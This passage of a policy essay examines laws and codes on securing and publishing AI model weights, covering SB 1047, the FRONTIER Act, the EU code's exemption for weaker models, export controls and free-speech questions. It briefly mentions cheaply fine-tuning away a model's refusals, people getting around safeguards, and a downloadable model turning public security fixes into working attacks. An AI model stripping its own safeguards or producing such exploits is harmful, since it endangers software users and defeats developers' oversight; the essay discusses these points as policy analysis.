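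Read literally, however, the definition of a derivative covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and removing a model's refusals can cost far less. A court might have closed this gap by treating the altered copy as the covered model itself. The bill's shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so an open release would not have violated it.

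The FRONTIER Act is less strict. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that has sold access to a model and then decides to publish its weights would have to reassess the risk without controls it may have relied on in its earlier assessment, such as monitoring users and closing accounts. The developer must explain in its framework how it identifies such modifications and updates the required disclosures. The Under Secretary would set the criteria for substantial modifications and could perhaps exempt small or harmless releases.

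That duty would require a developer to examine the risks of publishing its weights, but it would not set a level of risk at which the developer must keep them private. The government could still try to block a release with an emergency order, though it would have to act before the files went online.

The EU code's test of acceptable risk also applies to putting a model on the market. The test includes a safety margin that must allow for later improvements in the model's abilities and for people getting around its safeguards. Both are harder to control after an open release, so a developer should need a larger margin to publish a model than to sell access to it. The code lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to unacceptable risk, but this would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. One of the code's suggested safeguards is to hold the weights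 back at first and widen access gradually.

### Guarding weights before publication

Requiring a company to spend millions guarding a model's weights can make sense even if it may lawfully publish them the next day, because a company often doesn't know whether it will publish a model until it has tested it. If testers find that the model can help make a biological weapon, the company can decide to keep it private, but not if a thief has already copied the weights.

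The company may also want time between offering a model as a service and publishing it. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July. In those 11 days it could watch how customers used the model and postpone publication if something went wrong. Software companies could use such a delay to find and fix flaws before attackers had an unrestricted copy. They need that time because models can already help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

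A third reason is that weights stolen during training may not have any safeguards yet. This argument is weakened by the fact that a competent user can remove a published model's refusals too. It is stronger when the developer intends to keep the original private and publish a less dangerous version, such as one trained without detailed data on pathogens.

Theft also gives the weights to one party in secret. If the theft goes undetected, a foreign intelligence service may be the only outsider with the model, and nobody knows to prepare for it. Defenders are better placed after an open release because they know what attackers have and can study the same model.

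These are good reasons to guard weights until the company decides whether to publish them, but they don't ensure that it decides well. Under a law with only a security duty, a developer could spend a year protecting a dangerous model from spies and then publish it, which would let the same spies download it. The duty might even encourage publication, because a company could avoid paying for the $500 million secure facility in the earlier example by publishing the model that required it. Few companies would give up the revenue from a leading model for that reason, but one that made its money elsewhere might.

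A legislature worried enough about a model to require protection against states therefore needs a rule about releasing it. The rule could apply to far fewer models than the security duty, since most models worth guarding during development will probably be safe enough to publish.

### The EU exemption for weaker models

Under Commitment 6 of the EU code, signatories don't have to guard an unpublished model if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains nothing by stealing a model worse than one he can get for free.

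The exemption helps most companies that publish their models. Without it, a small laboratory planning an open release in six weeks would need to give its weights the same protection until then as a company that keeps its weights for years. The laboratory doesn't need that protection if its model is weaker than an existing open one. Only a company about to publish the most capable open model, or a model with an ability that no existing open model matches, must guard the weights before release.

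Under the exemption, how long a leading model stays protected depends on how fast open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that the gap on hacking tasks was four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier internal tests.

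Suppose a developer finishes a model three months before it starts selling access. If an open model overtakes it four months after sales begin, the developer has to guard the weights for seven months. If overtaking takes seven months instead, that rises to ten. A company that finishes a new model every six months will always have at least one to protect, so it can't dismantle its security each time an old model becomes exempt.

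Stealing a closed model is still worthwhile when open models are only a few months behind. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a stolen model with a four-month lead can do tasks twice as long as the best open model can, and one with a seven-month lead can do tasks about 3.4 times as long. A state that stole a model still in testing would get a larger lead, because these estimates compare open models only with released closed models.

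### Deciding which model is inferior

The code doesn't specify how to compare two models. Epoch AI's estimate uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Kimi K2.6, whose weights Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. The table shows how the exemption would apply to several closed models if this index were the legal test.

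| Closed model | Released | Score | Uncertainty range | Inferior to Kimi K2.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 147.3 to 157.3 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8 to 161.4 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.7 | 150.9 to 161.2 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.2 | 155.4 to 165.8 | No |

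Based on these scores, the code would have allowed Anthropic to stop guarding Opus 4.5 about five months after releasing it. Google would have had to keep guarding Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six days earlier. But the gap between Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 is only 1.7 points, and their ranges overlap almost completely. Some of the uncertainty probably affects every model's score in the same way, but a gap this small is still a poor basis for removing protection.

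The choice of ability matters even more. AISI compared closed models with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, but on longer simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, then seven months old. A thief planning long attacks would therefore still have gained something by stealing Opus 4.6. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

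An overall score could fail for the small biology model from the earlier example, which might score far below Kimi K2.6 on mathematics and programming but give much better help with pathogens. If "inferior" refers to average ability, the developer doesn't have to guard the model's weights.

The better reading is that a model is exempt only if a single open model is better at everything that could cause serious harm. The code requires readers to interpret its terms in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which supports this reading. But a developer could point out that the exemption omits the words "with regard to the same systemic risk", which other parts of the code use when comparing models.

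The developer makes the comparison, and Commitment 6 doesn't require anyone to approve it. Article 55 of the Act would still require adequate protection, and the AI Office could disagree with the comparison later, but by then the developer might have copied the weights to less secure servers. It would be safer for the AI Office to publish a list of open models and their results on dangerous tasks. A developer could then claim the exemption only if its model did worse on every task.

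In their definitions of harm, the two American bills, SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act, do not count harm from information that people could get elsewhere. But the other source can't be another covered model under SB 1047, or any foundation model under the FRONTIER Act. A developer therefore could not defend a release by arguing that a rival's similar model already gave the same dangerous advice.

### The dispute over open release

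Advocates of open release argue that people should be able to own the AI they depend on. In July 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter supporting open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is neutral on the issue. Anthropic didn't sign, and expressed support only for open models without dangerous capabilities. The post notes that the industry expects open models to become dangerously good at hacking within a year, so Anthropic's condition may soon exclude the most capable ones.

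Both sides of the debate over publishing weights cite hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. His objection is strongest just after a release, which is a reason to give defenders access before the weights become public.

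Another argument is that American restrictions would not eliminate open models. Just Security warned in August that shutting down American open-weight development would send users to Chinese models. NTIA had similarly noted in its report on open weights that the risks would persist if other capable countries did not also restrict release. This is a serious objection to a broad American ban, but a weaker one to restricting a model well ahead of every open rival. Keeping that model private would delay the spread of its abilities by months, even if others eventually caught up.

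The economic effects of publishing weights are also in dispute. The writer Dean Ball fears that free models will destroy the investment needed to build better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers who switch to an open model have decided that the closed model's advantage isn't worth the price. That may be right about open competition, but a rival that steals a company's weights isn't competing fairly for customers.

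Few of these arguments count against guarding weights before publication, because that duty doesn't take away any open model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes combining security with openness. Developers would get legal permission to work together against theft and distillation, since antitrust law might otherwise restrict such cooperation. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations.

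*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts American companies' open models. That exemption is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because a developer can correct a mistake in a hosted model after release but can't recall published weights.

### Export rules and published weights

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, so a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer but not to post them for anyone to download. One practical defence of the exemption, explained in Just Security, is that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users were, which would destroy open access.

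The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had no clear connection to that exemption. Mayer Brown called it novel for the department to treat a model itself as something it could control. Unlike a duty to secure weights, the order would presumably have prevented the publication of Fable 5's weights while it was in force, because publishing them would have given the model to foreign nationals.

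After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can restrict only some of the ways people get and use the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Tech Policy Press suggests that an American ban could cover websites that host the weights and cloud companies that run them. Such a ban could keep a dangerous model away from ordinary businesses, but a foreign intelligence service could still run its own copy.

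China may also restrict what its companies share. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of export-controlled technologies, many related to AI, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies must already register exports of these technologies while the ministry considers comments. It isn't clear whether an open release counts as an export. If the rules led Chinese developers to keep their best weights private, the gap between open and closed models would probably widen, and fewer models would qualify for the EU exemption.

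### Are weights speech?

An American law restricting publication could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein, share an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals court ruled for him because programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have followed its reasoning.

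Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning doesn't extend to weights. A programmer can read source code, but even a skilled engineer can't make sense of a model's billions of numbers by reading them. People share weights mainly so that computers can run them. Someone could learn about a model by studying its weights, but that isn't enough to make sharing them speech. People can also learn how padlocks work by studying one, and giving someone a padlock isn't normally speech.

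He allows some exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government could not simply ban the sale of a video game. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against regulation, but the government could still restrict that if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

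Rozenshtein was answering civil-society groups and academics who had warned that courts might apply the First Amendment to export controls on weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between his and theirs. It expresses doubt that a model's answers are communications from one human to another, but acknowledges that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional.

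Rozenshtein's distinction between reading and running seems sound for most releases, but no court appears to have settled whether weights are speech. Even if they are, a narrow limit on releasing them might survive a constitutional challenge. In a 2001 case about a program for decoding DVDs, a federal appeals court accepted that source code was speech and still upheld an order against distributing the program. The government would have at least as strong a reason to restrict a model that could help someone cause mass casualties.

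Whether developers need permission before publishing also matters. SB 1047 would have let them publish without it, but they could have been sued if the risk was unreasonable. A licensing system would make them wait for an official's approval, and American courts are especially suspicious of that when it affects speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Those protections would probably be clear criteria, quick decisions and a right to go to court, where the government would have to justify a refusal.

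A duty to guard only unreleased weights largely avoids limiting a developer's freedom to publish, because it restricts thieves and disobedient employees rather than a company that wants to publish. Drafters have to preserve that limit. If a statute required every copy of a dangerous model to stay on an isolated network, with no exception for publication, it would in effect ban open release, and a developer could challenge it on free-speech grounds too.
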